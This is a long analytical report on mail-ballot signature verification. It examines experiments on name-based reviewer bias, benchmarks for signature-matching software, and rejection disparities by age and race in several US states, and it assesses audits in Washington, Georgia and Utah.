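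### Whether the signatures could explain the gap

Each name appeared on only one pair of signatures. If the nine volunteers who received Hispanic names happened to sign less consistently than the other fifteen, participants would have rejected more of their signatures whatever names appeared above them.

The researchers answer that they assigned the names at random. Herndon (2026) gives the same answer in *The American Dilemma in Election Administration*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the study and its appendix, and adds that the volunteers were instructed to keep their two signatures consistent. Random assignment rules out a systematic link between the volunteers' own ethnicity and the names they signed, but with so few volunteers, one group can easily end up with less consistent signatures by chance.

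The statistical test does not allow for this, because it measures only how much the gap varied among the 1,797 participants, all of whom judged the same 24 pairs. Recruiting 10,000 more people would have narrowed the confidence interval but not increased the number of signatures tested.

How much this matters depends on how far the acceptance rate varied from one pair to another. Suppose the standard deviation between pairs was 15 percentage points. The gap between nine pairs and fifteen would then have a standard error of

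15 × √(1/9 + 1/15) ≈ 6.3 points.

That is larger than the gap the study found, and chance differences between the signatures would produce a gap at least as big about 40 percent of the time. The 5.5-point gap would be statistically significant by this method only if the standard deviation were below roughly 6 points. Genuine samples can vary much more than that. In Hicklin and colleagues' study, the share of examiners who correctly judged two samples to be definitely or probably by the same writer ranged from 32 to 100 percent.

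The Hispanic names were also longer, averaging 14.1 letters compared with 11.7 for the White names, and assigning names to volunteers at random could not balance this difference. A longer name gives the volunteer more chances to write something differently the second time, and gives the participant more places to look for a difference.

The participants' attitudes offer some separate evidence that the names mattered. Participants rated several social groups on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers subtracted each person's rating of immigrants from their rating of White people. In the model that also controlled for politics, moving from one end of this measure to the other was associated with a 7.5-percentage-point drop in acceptance of Hispanic-named signatures. For White-named signatures, the drop was 3.2 points and not statistically significant. But the two estimates' confidence intervals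 overlap widely, and when the researchers used ratings of Hispanics instead of immigrants, they found no significant relationship for either group of names.

Age had a larger association with strictness than these attitudes did. With other characteristics held constant, the oldest participants had an acceptance rate about 12 percentage points lower than the youngest for signatures with Hispanic names, and 19 points lower for those with White names. An office could therefore treat voters differently depending on who reviews their envelopes, even if no reviewer pays attention to names.

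The study makes an effect of names plausible, but its confidence interval greatly understates the uncertainty about how large the effect is.

### The same signatures under different names

Herndon's dissertation also contains an experiment that avoids this problem. In spring 2024, 787 White undergraduates at four universities judged four genuine pairs of signatures from CEDAR, a collection made for developing signature software. Herndon chose signatures that were hard enough to read that each could plausibly belong to either of two people. Two pairs were shown with either a Black or a White name, and the other two with either a Latino or a White name. For example, about half the students saw the name Jamal Spencer above one pair, and the others saw James Sullivan.

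On average, students were about equally likely to accept the signatures under minority and White names. Among students who rated White people and minority groups equally, the odds of acceptance were 1.28 times as high under the Black names as under the White ones, and 0.92 times as high under the Latino names. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Students who rated White people above minority groups were less likely to accept signatures under minority names. This pattern was clear for the Black names and for all four pairs together, but it was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level for the Latino names alone. Few students held extreme views in either direction, so the model's predictions for such people are uncertain. The instructions may have strengthened the pattern because they described the signatures as coming from a petition to expand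 health care for immigrants, a subject that would not appear on an envelope for an ordinary election.

The student experiment is consistent with the Washington result. The acceptance rates in Washington give an odds ratio of about 0.80 between Hispanic and White names. A rough 95 percent interval for the Latino names in the student experiment runs from 0.70 to 1.21, which includes both 0.80 and 1 (no difference). The Washington result therefore still needs a larger test in which each signature appears under both kinds of name. Herndon suggests repeating the experiment with election workers, who took part in neither study.

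### Reviewers' politics

In *Validating Vote-by-Mail Ballots* (2026), Enrijeta Shino and Daniel Smith examined whether people's politics affected how well they recognised matching signatures. Participants looked for a matching pair in a grid of eight similar signatures. According to Herndon, people who had supported Donald Trump in 2020 had a 39.4 percent chance of finding it, compared with 60.6 percent for everyone else.

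Those figures add up to exactly 100 percent, which would be a coincidence if they were two separate success rates. They may instead be each group's share of the correct answers. If so, readers can tell little about accuracy without knowing how many people were in each group, since the larger group would normally give more correct answers.

If these figures are success rates, the difference is large, but the task is unlike an election worker's. Patience and a good visual memory help in finding a match among eight signatures. An election worker compares the signature on one envelope with its references and decides whether the differences are too great. Someone could be bad at finding matches and still make few false rejections by being lenient.

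### How researchers test software

Research on signature software distinguishes two kinds of false signature. A "skilled forgery" imitates the target's signature. A "random forgery" does not imitate it and is usually another person's ordinary signature. Random forgeries are much easier to detect.

Tests also differ in whether the software was trained on signatures from the people being tested. A writer-dependent system trains on each person's signatures, but election offices need a writer-independent system, which uses one model for everyone. *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (2026) describes one such system for scanned signatures. Its researchers say that training only on random forgeries has limitations and that harder examples could improve performance. They tested the system on CEDAR and two other standard signature collections,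 one of them synthetic.

*Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction* describes SigDiffuser, a neural model trained to reconstruct damaged signatures. Part of each signature was digitally crumpled until its strokes were unrecognisable, and the model had to reconstruct that part using an intact piece from elsewhere in the same signature. Because the intact piece showed different letters, the model could not simply copy it and had to learn features that carry across a person's handwriting, such as slant and the way strokes join. SigDiffuser was tested on signatures in Bengali, Hindi, Chinese, Persian and English, including a test with a single reference signature and writers absent from the training data. It performed better than earlier models for scanned signatures.

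Researchers often report an "equal error rate". They adjust the threshold until the percentage of genuine signatures the software rejects equals the percentage of forgeries it accepts, and give that percentage as the result. This lets them compare systems that use different scoring scales.

*GAFSV-Net* (2026) reports equal error rates for a system that uses recorded pen movements instead of scanned images. Against skilled forgeries, the rates on four signature collections were 2.97, 3.45, 5.57 and 5.94 percent. Against random forgeries, the rate did not exceed 3.78 percent on any collection. The system did well partly because forgers failed to match fine changes in pen speed. Ballot envelopes do not record speed, so these rates do not show how accurate election software is.

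### Why benchmark results may not carry over to envelopes

The conditions in which people sign strongly affect the results. *GAFSV-Net* reports error rates of 3.45 percent and 5.94 percent on two collections of signatures recorded with the same device and set-up. The researchers think the first collection was easier because people gave all their signatures in a single controlled setting, which kept each person's signatures similar. Mail voters do not sign under such uniform conditions.

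Benchmarks usually have better reference signatures than election offices do. The lowest error rate above relied on four references per writer, recorded in the same way as the signature under test. CEDAR has 24 genuine signatures from each of its 55 writers. An election office may have only one, from an electronic pad. In the Washington experiment, people did badly when comparing touchscreen signatures with ink ones, but software was not tested on the same pairs.

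False signatures in benchmarks also differ from those in elections. A benchmark forger has an example of the target's signature to copy. Someone who steals a ballot from a stranger's mailbox may never have seen the voter's signature, while a relative may know it well. Benchmarks do not show how common each kind of impostor is among mail ballots, so the average false acceptance rate in an election could be higher or lower than in the test.

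An equal error rate is also a poor target for an election office. A system with a rate of 3 percent would flag about 30,000 of every million genuine signatures. If 100 of the million envelopes carried skilled forgeries, it would catch 97. At 6 percent, it would flag about 60,000 and catch 94. An office might reasonably choose a much lower threshold, but it would then need the false acceptance rate at that setting, which a single equal error rate doesn't provide.

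### The lack of public tests of election software

Herndon writes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition systems, has no standard benchmark or test data for ASV. Herndon's dissertation also quotes a 2020 study of California elections by Janover and Westphal, who found that federal and state rules for electronic voting systems do not cover these products. Washington requires state approval of the software, but voters cannot learn from that approval how often it makes mistakes.

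Public information about errors in different groups of voters is just as scarce. Herndon and colleagues suggest that software could reduce the influence of reviewers' attitudes, provided it is publicly audited and trained people can override it. Software that compares only the signatures would not be influenced by a printed name, as a person might be. It could still make more errors for people whose handwriting was uncommon in its training data, or whose signatures change more because of age or disability. The benchmark collections cover several scripts, but good results in Persian and English do not show whether a product is equally accurate for 20-year-old and 80-year-old voters in Nevada.

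NIST's 2019 tests of face recognition compared errors across demographic groups, and signature software could be tested for false rejections in the same way. The test would not need to be large. If the software referred 20 percent of genuine signatures from one group for human review and 25 percent from another, a standard sample-size calculation suggests that about 1,100 voters from each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Election staff could watch volunteers sign sample envelopes at polling places, then use the software to compare those signatures with the reference signatures already on file.

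Measuring false acceptances would be harder, because someone would have to produce realistic forgeries. The SigDiffuser paper cites that difficulty as a reason signature data is scarce. A test could start with strangers' signatures, then use imitations by relatives, and report the two results separately. It would also have to use the same references and threshold as the county, since a good result with four clean references would be weak evidence about an office that has only one.

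## Whose ballots are rejected: evidence from voting records

Unlike experiments with volunteers, voting records show whose ballots officials reject in real elections, but they don't show who signed each envelope. A group's higher rejection rate could mean that officials rejected more of its genuine signatures or that someone else signed more of its envelopes. Known fraud is far too rare to explain the differences below, but relatives signing each other's envelopes might explain some of them.

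### Challenges, cures and rejections in Washington

Washington keeps unusually detailed records. In a 2026 report, Allard and colleagues examined the 23.9 million ballots that voters returned in the state's August primaries and November general elections from 2020 to 2024. They found that 1.6 percent of the ballots were challenged and that about 60 percent of those challenges were cured.

Staff sometimes accept a challenged signature on a second look, without hearing from the voter, and the state counts that as a cure too. *Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* (Allard, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same elections, separates the two kinds of cure. About three-quarters of the cures followed a notice to the voter. Staff cleared the rest themselves, reversing roughly 15 percent of their offices' challenges.

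Officials ultimately rejected 274,278 ballots, or 1.1 percent, according to the UW Elections Database. Based on its percentages, about 121,000 of these had mismatched signatures, 115,000 were late and 38,000 had no signature. The main cause was lateness in primaries and signature mismatch in general elections.

The table shows the 2025 report's figures by group. The challenge and cure columns cover both kinds of election and include missing signatures, while the two rejection columns cover only general elections.

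| Voters | Ballots challenged | Challenges cured | Rejected for mismatch | Rejected as late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–25 | 5.2% | 46.9% | 2.56% | 0.53% |
| Aged 26–45 | 2.2% | 55.1% | 0.86% | 0.33% |
| Aged 46–65 | 1.1% | 63.5% | 0.29% | 0.26% |
| Aged 66 or older | 0.7% | 73.4% | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| Asian | 2.0% | 48.6% | 0.94% | 0.32% |
| Black | 1.8% | 51.5% | 0.79% | 0.31% |
| Hispanic | 2.2% | 50.7% | 0.96% | 0.31% |
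| White | 1.5% | 60.1% | 0.50% | 0.26% |

Age makes the largest difference. Voters aged 18 to 25 cast about 7 percent of the ballots but received 23 percent of the challenges. In general elections, they had one in 39 ballots rejected for a signature mismatch, 28 times the rate for voters aged 66 or older.

Washington's voter file does not include race, so the researchers estimated it from each voter's surname and neighbourhood. Their method gives each voter a probability of belonging to each group and adds these up across voters. It works well for Hispanic and Asian voters, whose surnames are often distinctive, but less well for telling Black voters from White ones. It cannot identify Native American voters.

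The racial gaps in the table arise both from how often staff challenge ballots and from how often those challenges go uncured. Multiplying a group's challenge rate by its uncured share gives the percentage of its ballots lost to signature problems. This was 2.2 × 0.493 = 1.08 percent for Hispanic voters and 1.5 × 0.399 = 0.60 percent for White voters, so Hispanic voters were about 1.8 times as likely to lose a ballot this way. Staff challenged them 1.47 times as often as White voters, and their challenges went uncured 1.24 times as often. For Black voters, the two stages contributed about equally, with ratios of 1.20 and 1.22 relative to White voters. If cure rates were equal, the gaps would be smaller, but Hispanic and Black voters would still lose ballots more often than White voters.

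Some of the difference in cure rates arises before election offices send notices to voters. Staff cleared 15.2 percent of White voters' challenged ballots without a notice, compared with 12.6 percent for Hispanic voters and 11.5 percent for Asian voters. The figure for Black voters was 15.0 percent, almost the same as for White voters, so nearly all of the difference that left Black voters with a lower cure rate arose after the notices went out.

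Staff challenged 1.6 percent of ballots both in metropolitan counties and elsewhere. But after a notice, voters cured 42.0 percent of challenged ballots in metropolitan counties and 53.5 percent elsewhere. The published figures do not measure how persistently each office followed up its letters.

The challenge rate was 1.4 percent for women, 1.8 percent for men, and 4.6 percent for people who registered their gender as "other". The last rate is based on only 278 challenged ballots, but its confidence interval, 4.1 to 5.2 percent, is well above the rates for women and men. Allard and colleagues point to evidence that people's signatures may change when they transition. Voters in this group may also be younger than average, and the rates are not adjusted for age.

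### Hispanic and White surnames

Herndon and colleagues compared ballot rejections by surname in six Washington general elections from 2019 to 2024, using about 707,000 ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames and 13.0 million from voters with White surnames. They looked most closely at nine counties in central Washington, each more than 20 percent Hispanic.

| | Mismatch, White | Mismatch, Hispanic | Late, White | Late, Hispanic |
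|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Washington | 0.46% | 1.03% | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| Nine central counties | 0.31% | 0.98% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Adams County | 0.70% | 3.04% | 0.43% | 0.62% |
| Benton County | 0.34% | 1.14% | 0.43% | 0.37% |
| Yakima County | 0.09% | 0.39% | 0.36% | 0.54% |

If their mismatch rate had been the same as that of White voters, officials statewide would have rejected about 4,000 fewer ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames over the six elections.

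All nine central counties rejected Hispanic voters' signatures at least 2.4 times as often as White voters' signatures, so the gap does not arise simply because Hispanic voters live in stricter counties. Rejection rates also differed greatly between counties. In both Adams and Yakima, the rate for Hispanic voters was a little over four times the rate for White voters, but Hispanic voters in Adams had ballots rejected for mismatched signatures nearly eight times as often as those in Yakima. White voters in Adams were also more likely to have a ballot rejected for this reason than Hispanic voters in Yakima. The state auditor's review of the 2020 election likewise found that where a voter lived was the most significant factor in rejection (O'Sullivan, 2022, *Washington counties rejected ballots from people of color, men, younger voters*).

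### What late ballots can and cannot show

Herndon and colleagues used late ballots to separate officials' decisions from voters' behaviour. Staff identify late ballots by checking a date or time, which requires no judgment. If Hispanic voters had more ballots rejected simply because they were less familiar with mail voting, the researchers argue, the gap between Hispanic and White voters should be similar for late ballots and mismatched signatures. Statewide, the mismatch rate exceeded the late rate by 0.17 percentage points for White surnames and 0.66 points for Hispanic ones. The researchers concluded that bias among officials was the most likely explanation for the difference.

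Trouble with deadlines and instructions would probably raise both kinds of rejection, so it cannot easily explain a large gap in only one of them. But a signature can be rejected for reasons unrelated to knowing the rules. For example, a voter who posts the ballot a week early may have only one reference signature on file, written on a signature pad years ago for a driving licence.

The same test can be applied to age. In Washington's general elections, the mismatch rate was 2.03 points higher than the late rate for voters aged 18 to 25, and 0.07 points lower than the late rate for voters aged 66 or older. By the researchers' reasoning, this would mean officials are far more prejudiced against young voters than against Hispanic ones. Changing handwriting and a lack of good reference signatures are more plausible reasons for the age gap, and the late-ballot comparison cannot rule them out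 for Hispanic voters.

Age could also explain part of the Hispanic gap, since Hispanic voters tend to be younger and the surname analysis does not adjust for age. The following calculation applies Washington's actual mismatch rates to invented age distributions.

| Age | Share of Hispanic ballots (invented) | Share of White ballots (invented) | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 15% | 6% | 2.56% |
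| 26–45 | 42% | 25% | 0.86% |
| 46–65 | 31% | 35% | 0.29% |
| 66 or older | 12% | 34% | 0.09% |

With these shares, officials would reject 0.85 percent of Hispanic voters' ballots and 0.50 percent of White voters' ballots even if they treated everyone of the same age alike. The University of Washington's estimates are 0.96 and 0.50 percent. The calculation somewhat overstates the role of age, because Hispanic voters are younger on average and any bias against them has already raised the rates for the younger groups. The calculated Hispanic rate is also only 1.7 times the White rate, so age alone is unlikely to explain a threefold gap in central Washington.

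Differences in the rate of late ballots can reflect mail service as well as voter behavior. In Washington's August 2026 primary, the rejection rate for late postmarks was 32 percent higher than in August 2024, and rural counties had the highest rates, according to KNKX's *Record number of WA mail-in ballots uncounted after primary election, report finds* (2026). State officials blamed a change in how the Postal Service postmarks mail. That change came after the elections that Herndon and colleagues studied.

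Surnames are an imperfect guide to ethnicity because people have mixed ancestry and change their names, through marriage or otherwise. Misclassifying voters would normally make the measured gap too small. When the researchers counted only voters whose first and last names were both Hispanic or both White, the statewide ratio rose from 2.22 to 2.55. Reviewers may react more strongly to more obviously Hispanic names, or the stricter rule may only sort voters more accurately. The surname is arguably a better measure than the voter's own identity for testing reviewers' reactions, because the name is what reviewers see.

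The ballot records that Herndon and colleagues used also show only the final result, after any cure, so unequal curing must account for some of the gap, though probably not most of it. In the University of Washington's figures, Hispanic voters' challenges for mismatch went uncured 1.24 times as often as White voters' challenges. If the same ratio applied to these records, removing the effect of unequal curing would lower the disparity from 2.22 to about 1.8, and the remaining disparity would come from the original challenges.

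### Age within racial groups in California

Herndon's dissertation examines ballot rejections by both age and race in California's 2022 general election, estimating race from surnames and neighbourhoods. Statewide, officials rejected about 3 percent of ballots from voters aged 18 to 24 for mismatched signatures, compared with 0.13 percent from those aged 65 or older. Riverside County is an example of how age can affect a comparison between ethnic groups.

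| Riverside County, mismatch rejections | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | about 0.4% | about 0.9% |
| Under 25 | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Over 65 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Overall, Hispanic voters' ballots were rejected at more than twice the rate of White voters' ballots, but among the youngest voters the White rate was slightly higher. At least part of the overall gap therefore exists because the county's Hispanic voters were younger. Among the oldest voters, the Hispanic rate was double the White rate, but both were so low that rounding could greatly change the ratio.

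The dissertation's abstract attributes the racial gaps "largely" to age, while the California chapter says only that age partly explains them. The chapter's evidence supports the more cautious wording, because the analysis does not calculate how large the gap would be if each group had the same age distribution or account for voters' experience with mail ballots. Still, the Riverside figures are a reason to be careful with the Washington surname study, which attributes the gap mainly to bias without adjusting for age.

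### Experience and race in Florida and Georgia

Researchers studying Florida and Georgia can use the race that voters gave when they registered. In *Vote-by-mail Ballot Rejection and Experience with Mail-in Voting*, Cottrell, Herron and Smith (2021) found that inexperienced mail voters were up to three times as likely as experienced ones to have a ballot rejected in Florida's general elections of 2016, 2018 and 2020. Experienced voters were those who had voted by mail in the two previous general elections, and inexperienced voters were those who had voted in person in both. The difference applied to late ballots as well as defective signatures, and its size varied with race, age and party.

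Experience with mail voting does not fully explain the differences between age groups. Young Florida voters who had used mail ballots before still returned them late more often than older voters who had not. Experience could help both because voters learn the procedure and because offices that keep signatures from earlier envelopes have a supply of recent ones for comparison. Rejection records cannot separate these two effects.

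Florida, like Washington, had gaps between groups of voters both in initial rejections and in cures. In *Casting, Rejecting, and Curing Vote-by-Mail Ballots in Florida's 2020 General Election*, Smith (2021) studied the 4.6 million mail ballots that arrived on time. The Miami Herald reported that racial and ethnic minority voters were over 60 percent more likely than White voters to have their ballots initially rejected, before they had a chance to cure them. The ACLU of Florida's earlier *Vote-By-Mail Ballots Cast in Florida*, on the 2012 and 2016 elections, found that minority and young voters were also less likely to cure a ballot once officials had flagged it.

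It is less clear how much of the racial gap remains after adjusting for other differences. One of the main studies, *Voting by Mail and Ballot Rejection* (Baringer, Herron and Smith, 2020), examined Florida's 2018 election. Herndon and colleagues cite it as finding more signature rejections among Hispanic voters but no significant difference in late ballots. *Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* (Wilding, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Central Florida, describes the study as finding no significant racial difference after accounting for party and gender. The two accounts may refer to different models in the paper.

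Wilding's analysis of 4.7 million Florida ballots from 2020 found that Black and Hispanic voters were more likely to have a signature mismatch, even after accounting for age, gender, party affiliation, household size and past mail voting. The model compared voters within the same county, so differences between counties do not explain the gap. But it included no information about reference signatures, so the analysis cannot show whether reviewers treated equally good signatures differently.

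In Georgia's 2018 general election, Asian, Latino and Black voters were significantly more likely than White voters to have an on-time ballot rejected, according to a 2022 study by Shino, Suttmann-Lea and Smith that Herndon and colleagues summarise. The study found no significant difference in on-time rejections between voters aged 18 to 22 and those aged 60 or older, although the younger group returned more ballots late. Georgia therefore lacks the strong age gap found in Washington, California and Florida, so its racial gap cannot simply be a by-product of one.

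### Language and disability

There is less evidence about language, and it is older. Allard and colleagues cite a California study of the 2012 general election, which found higher rejection rates among voters who had asked for ballot materials in a language other than English. Those rates combine different reasons for rejection. A language difficulty could cause a voter to miss the deadline or misunderstand a cure letter, but it would not by itself make two genuine signatures look different. Comparing how often these voters' ballots are challenged with how often they are cured would show whether translation could help. *Understanding Trends in Challenged and Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State*, the University of Washington team's 2026 conference presentation (Allard, Wright and colleagues), recommends more translation.

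None of these studies reports rejection rates by disability. The Washington file that the university researchers used includes voters' age and gender but not disability status, so the analysis cannot show how often people with tremors, poor sight or the effects of a stroke have their ballots rejected. Age is a poor substitute for disability status, because many disabled voters are young and many older voters sign without difficulty.

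In Florida, Wilding found that the likelihood of a mismatch fell with age until about 72 and then rose again. Wilding suggested that older people may find writing harder, or have a relative or carer sign for them. The exact turning point is uncertain because Wilding assumed a U-shaped curve, and the many younger voters strongly influence its shape. Washington's figures put everyone aged 66 or older into one group, so they could hide a similar rise.

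Some disabled voters rely on another person to sign documents under a power of attorney. Florida does not allow this for mail ballots, and an election office would record the helper's signature as a mismatch. Some counties print a warning beside the signature box, while others print it elsewhere on the envelope, where the helper may not see it. Better software could not solve this problem, because someone else signed for the voter, even if the ballot reflects the voter's choices.

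### Telling the explanations apart

If reviewers respond to voters' names, hiding the printed names should narrow the gap. An office could test this by giving a random sample of real envelopes to two sets of reviewers and covering the names for one set, though legible signatures would still reveal some names. It could also use records of who reviewed each envelope to compare individual reviewers. If it assigns envelopes at random, each reviewer should see a similar mix of handwriting. If one reviewer still rejects a much larger share of Hispanic voters' signatures than colleagues do, but no larger share of other voters' signatures, the reviewer is probably the cause.

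To test the effect of poor reference signatures, researchers would need the number, date and source of each voter's references. Washington offices mostly use the signature a voter gave when getting a driver's licence, and a young voter may have no other on file. Some Washington counties have begun asking voters for an updated signature. If they asked randomly chosen voters first, researchers could compare those voters with the ones still waiting to see how many challenges a newer reference prevents.

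Changing handwriting and old reference signatures are hard to tell apart as causes of a mismatch because both make the signatures on file a poor match. Several dated signatures from each voter would help distinguish them. If a 22-year-old's envelope signature matches one from last month but not one from age 16, the old reference is the problem, and replacing it should work. If two signatures from the same week also look different, the voter signs inconsistently, and one new reference will help less.

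Wilding tested whether relatives signing each other's envelopes could explain the racial gaps, since Black and Hispanic voters in Florida live in larger households on average. Mismatches increased only slightly with the number of voters at an address. In the model, a person living alone had about a 9 in 100,000 chance of a mismatch, and a second voter in the household raised it by about 1 in 100,000. Household size did not explain the higher rates for Black and Hispanic voters.

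Families may mix up envelopes more often than the small effect suggests. Florida officials told Wilding that swaps were common and that they could usually resolve them if both envelopes came back. Washington counties can also accept swapped signatures without issuing a challenge. Such swaps may never be recorded as mismatches, so rejection records are a poor way to count them. An office could instead log each swap its staff discover. Wilding proposed printing the voter's name under the signature line, as in an envelope design by the Center for Civic Design, but could not test the idea.

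Researchers studying differences in cure rates need to know when and how the election office sent each notice and whether the voter replied. Young people move often, so a letter may go to an old address. In California in 2022, the postal service could not deliver nearly 6 percent of ballots sent to voters under 35, compared with about 1 percent for those over 65. People who never received a ballot had nothing to cure, but the difference suggests that letters are a weaker safeguard for young voters. An office could send letters to all voters who need to cure their ballots, also text a randomly chosen group of them, and compare the cure rates.

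### Counties with and without software

None of these studies compares gaps by age or race between places that use ASV and places that do not. The closest evidence is the variation among California counties. In 2025, Los Angeles rejected 0.36 percent of ballots for signature mismatch and Fresno rejected about 2 percent. Herndon suggests that stricter software, weaker training or less effective curing could explain such differences, but does not test any of these explanations.

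Signature-matching software could produce unequal results across ethnic groups without being able to tell a Black voter's signature from a White voter's, which Wilding doubted a machine could do. If the software referred more young voters' envelopes to staff, it would also refer more from any ethnic group with many young voters.

Comparing counties that have ASV with those that do not could mislead, because the counties that have it are mostly large, with different voters and more staff. A better study would follow each county before and after it adopted the software and compare the change with that in counties that kept their old procedure. It would need the threshold in force at each election and the age and ethnicity of the voters whose envelopes the software referred to staff. Final rejection rates would not be enough, because they would not change if the software referred twice as many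 young voters' signatures and staff then cleared the extra ones.

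## Audits and changes of procedure in election offices

An auditor can check election officials' decisions by having new reviewers look at the same signatures or by asking voters whether they signed. Most audits use only new reviewers. If a genuine signature looks unlike the one on file, both the officials and the new reviewers may wrongly reject it.

### Washington's audit of the 2020 election

Washington's legislature ordered an audit of ballot rejections in the 2020 general election. The Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) excludes late ballots, which counties recorded inconsistently. Officials rejected just under 30,000 of about 4.2 million ballots, or 0.72 percent, nearly all for missing or mismatched signatures. The rate ranged from 0.04 percent in Columbia County to 1.50 percent in Franklin County.

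Differences between the counties' voters do not explain this range. When the auditors used a statistical model to hold age, estimated race, income, education and voting history constant, voters in some counties were still four to seven times as likely as voters in others to have a ballot rejected because of a signature problem. For mismatches alone, the largest difference between counties was 18-fold.

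| Voters | Ballots rejected |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–21 | 2.68% |
| Aged 65 or older | 0.17% |
| Black | 2.49% |
| Hispanic | 1.57% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.24% |
| White | 0.63% |

The youngest voters' rejection rate was nearly 16 times that of the oldest voters, but the ratio fell to almost three in the model. Voting history probably accounts for much of the reduction, because each earlier ballot a voter had cast lowered the likelihood of rejection by 30 percent, and young voters have cast few. So inexperience, or something that goes with it, accounts for part of the age gap.

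Voters who had a ballot rejected in the 2020 primary were almost four times as likely as others to have one rejected in the general election. An old reference signature or inconsistent handwriting would produce this pattern, while a single reviewer's mistake would not usually affect the same voter twice.

The auditors' estimate that Black voters lost 2.49 percent of their ballots to signature problems is uncertain. The University of Washington's figures for 2020 to 2024 imply a rate of about 0.9 percent, although the two sources nearly agree about White voters. The auditors seem to have assigned each voter to a single racial category, whereas the university researchers added up each voter's probabilities of belonging to each category. Because most neighbourhoods in Washington are largely White, the auditors' method may classify an unrepresentative group of voters as Black. The auditors also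 estimated that, with other factors held constant, Black voters were twice as likely as White voters to have a ballot rejected. In King County, which includes Seattle, ballots in languages other than English were 47 percent more likely to fail than English ones.

### What the auditors' second look measured

The auditors also checked individual decisions. They drew a random sample of 7,257 ballots from the 3.6 million that 16 counties had either accepted or rejected for a mismatched signature. These counties handled 87 percent of the state's ballots and were the only ones that kept images of their envelope signatures. Parascript's SignatureXpert software compared the signatures first. If it found a match and the county had accepted the ballot, the auditors counted the decision as correct. They examined the signatures themselves whenever the software and the county disagreed or the software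 flagged a possible forgery.

At least one auditor disagreed with the county on 542 ballots. Most of the auditors who reviewed the ballot disagreed with the county on 201 of these. Two experienced employees of the Secretary of State's office made the final decision on those 201 and sided against the county on 158. After weighting the sample to represent all 3.6 million ballots, the auditors estimated that 98.7 percent of the counties' decisions were appropriate.

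The 98.7 percent agreement rate mostly reflects acceptances, because rejections are a tiny part of the total. Applied to all ballots, the 1.3 percent disagreement rate comes to about 47,000. The whole state rejected fewer than 30,000 ballots, so at least 17,000 of the disputed decisions would have been acceptances. The true number may be much higher, since The Spokesman-Review reported that the auditors agreed with 98 percent of the rejections they reviewed. The auditors also found that counties with low rejection rates were more willing to accept inconclusive signatures.

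Those acceptances may have been correct. The auditors compared images and did not ask voters whether they had signed, so their results measure agreement between reviewers. A county that accepts a shaky but genuine signature does worse in such an audit than a county that rejects it. Reviewers can also agree on nearly all rejections even if most rejected signatures are genuine, as the earlier calculation suggests.

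The audit had another gap because it used SignatureXpert to clear the easy cases. No auditor would have seen a good imitation that both the county and the software had accepted.

The auditors examined the 542 disputed ballots for bias and found no pattern by race or ethnicity. A sample of that size could reveal only a large effect. For example, if it included 100 Hispanic and 300 White voters, and counties had rejected about half the ballots in each group, the rejection rates would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. The Washington experiment by Herndon and colleagues found a gap of 5.5 points between Hispanic and White names. The auditors might also have shared any bias the county reviewers had.

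A closer study of practices in ten counties did not explain much of the variation either. Some reviewers said they looked for at least three similarities, while others could not say how many they needed. The five counties with low rejection rates cured 65 percent of challenged ballots, and the five with high rates cured 50 percent. If two counties challenged equal shares of their ballots, curing 65 percent instead of 50 would cut final rejections by 30 percent, which is too little to produce a fourfold gap.

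### Asking voters in Cobb County, Georgia

Donald Trump lost Georgia by about 12,000 votes in November 2020 and claimed fraud. The next month, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger ordered a review of absentee envelopes in Cobb County, in suburban Atlanta. The Georgia Secretary of State's *3rd Strike Against Voter Fraud Claims Means They're Out*, which announced the results, cited credible allegations that the county had not followed signature procedures in the June primaries. State investigators examined 15,118 of the county's 150,431 absentee envelopes, from 30 randomly selected boxes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. They also spoke to some voters.

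The audit of mail-in ballot signatures in Cobb County, Georgia, found two envelopes with faulty signatures and no fraud. Capitol Beat's *Mail-in ballot signature audit for Cobb County finds no fraud* (2020) explained that one voter had signed in the wrong place and another had signed for her spouse. The official report gave the county a "99.99% accuracy rate" for following correct procedures, according to Brumback's Associated Press story, *Georgia county absentee ballot envelope audit finds no fraud*.

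Ten accepted envelopes had a mismatched or missing signature. Investigators contacted the voters, who confirmed that they had submitted the ballots, according to an Atlanta Journal-Constitution story quoted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2020). Counting those ten as procedural errors would lower the accuracy rate to about 99.9 percent.

Those conversations are more direct evidence than a second look at the images. In all ten cases, the ballot came from the right voter even though the signature was missing or looked wrong. But ten is a small sample. If 26 percent of such envelopes came from someone else, there would still be a 5 percent chance of finding none in ten. A voter can also truthfully confirm submitting a ballot that a relative signed.

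The larger sample puts a limit on how much fraud could have gone undetected in the county. Investigators examined about a tenth of the envelopes, so a fraudulent envelope had about a 90 percent chance of being left out of the sample. If the county had received 44 fraudulent envelopes, the chance that all 44 were left out would be just under 1 percent. The limit assumes that investigators would have recognised any fraudulent envelope they examined and that these envelopes were not concentrated in a few boxes. A skilled imitation could pass unnoticed, because investigators had no reason to call a voter whose signature looked right.

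The reported findings concern ballots that the county should perhaps have stopped. They do not show how many genuine ballots it rejected.

### Checking before the envelope is opened in Utah

Utah used to audit signatures just before counties certified their results. By then staff had separated the ballots from the envelopes, so they could not remove a wrongly accepted vote. A 2023 law moved the audit earlier, while the ballots are still in their envelopes. A trained person who took no part in the original review now checks 1 percent of the signatures in each batch. The audit covers decisions by people and by machines.

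*Election Audits and Election Security* (Cann, Monson and Murray, 2023), a report for Utah's lieutenant governor, draws on interviews in nine counties. The clerks said they found "few, if any" errors in the signature audit. These are self-reports, with no count of signatures checked or errors found.

A 1 percent audit can find a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. If a software fault affected one in every 100 envelopes in a county of 100,000 voters, the sample would probably contain about ten affected envelopes. If staff had accepted ten false signatures, the chance that the sample included any of them would be less than 10 percent. With 100 false signatures, the chance would be 63 percent, and the auditor would still have to recognise the signature as false.

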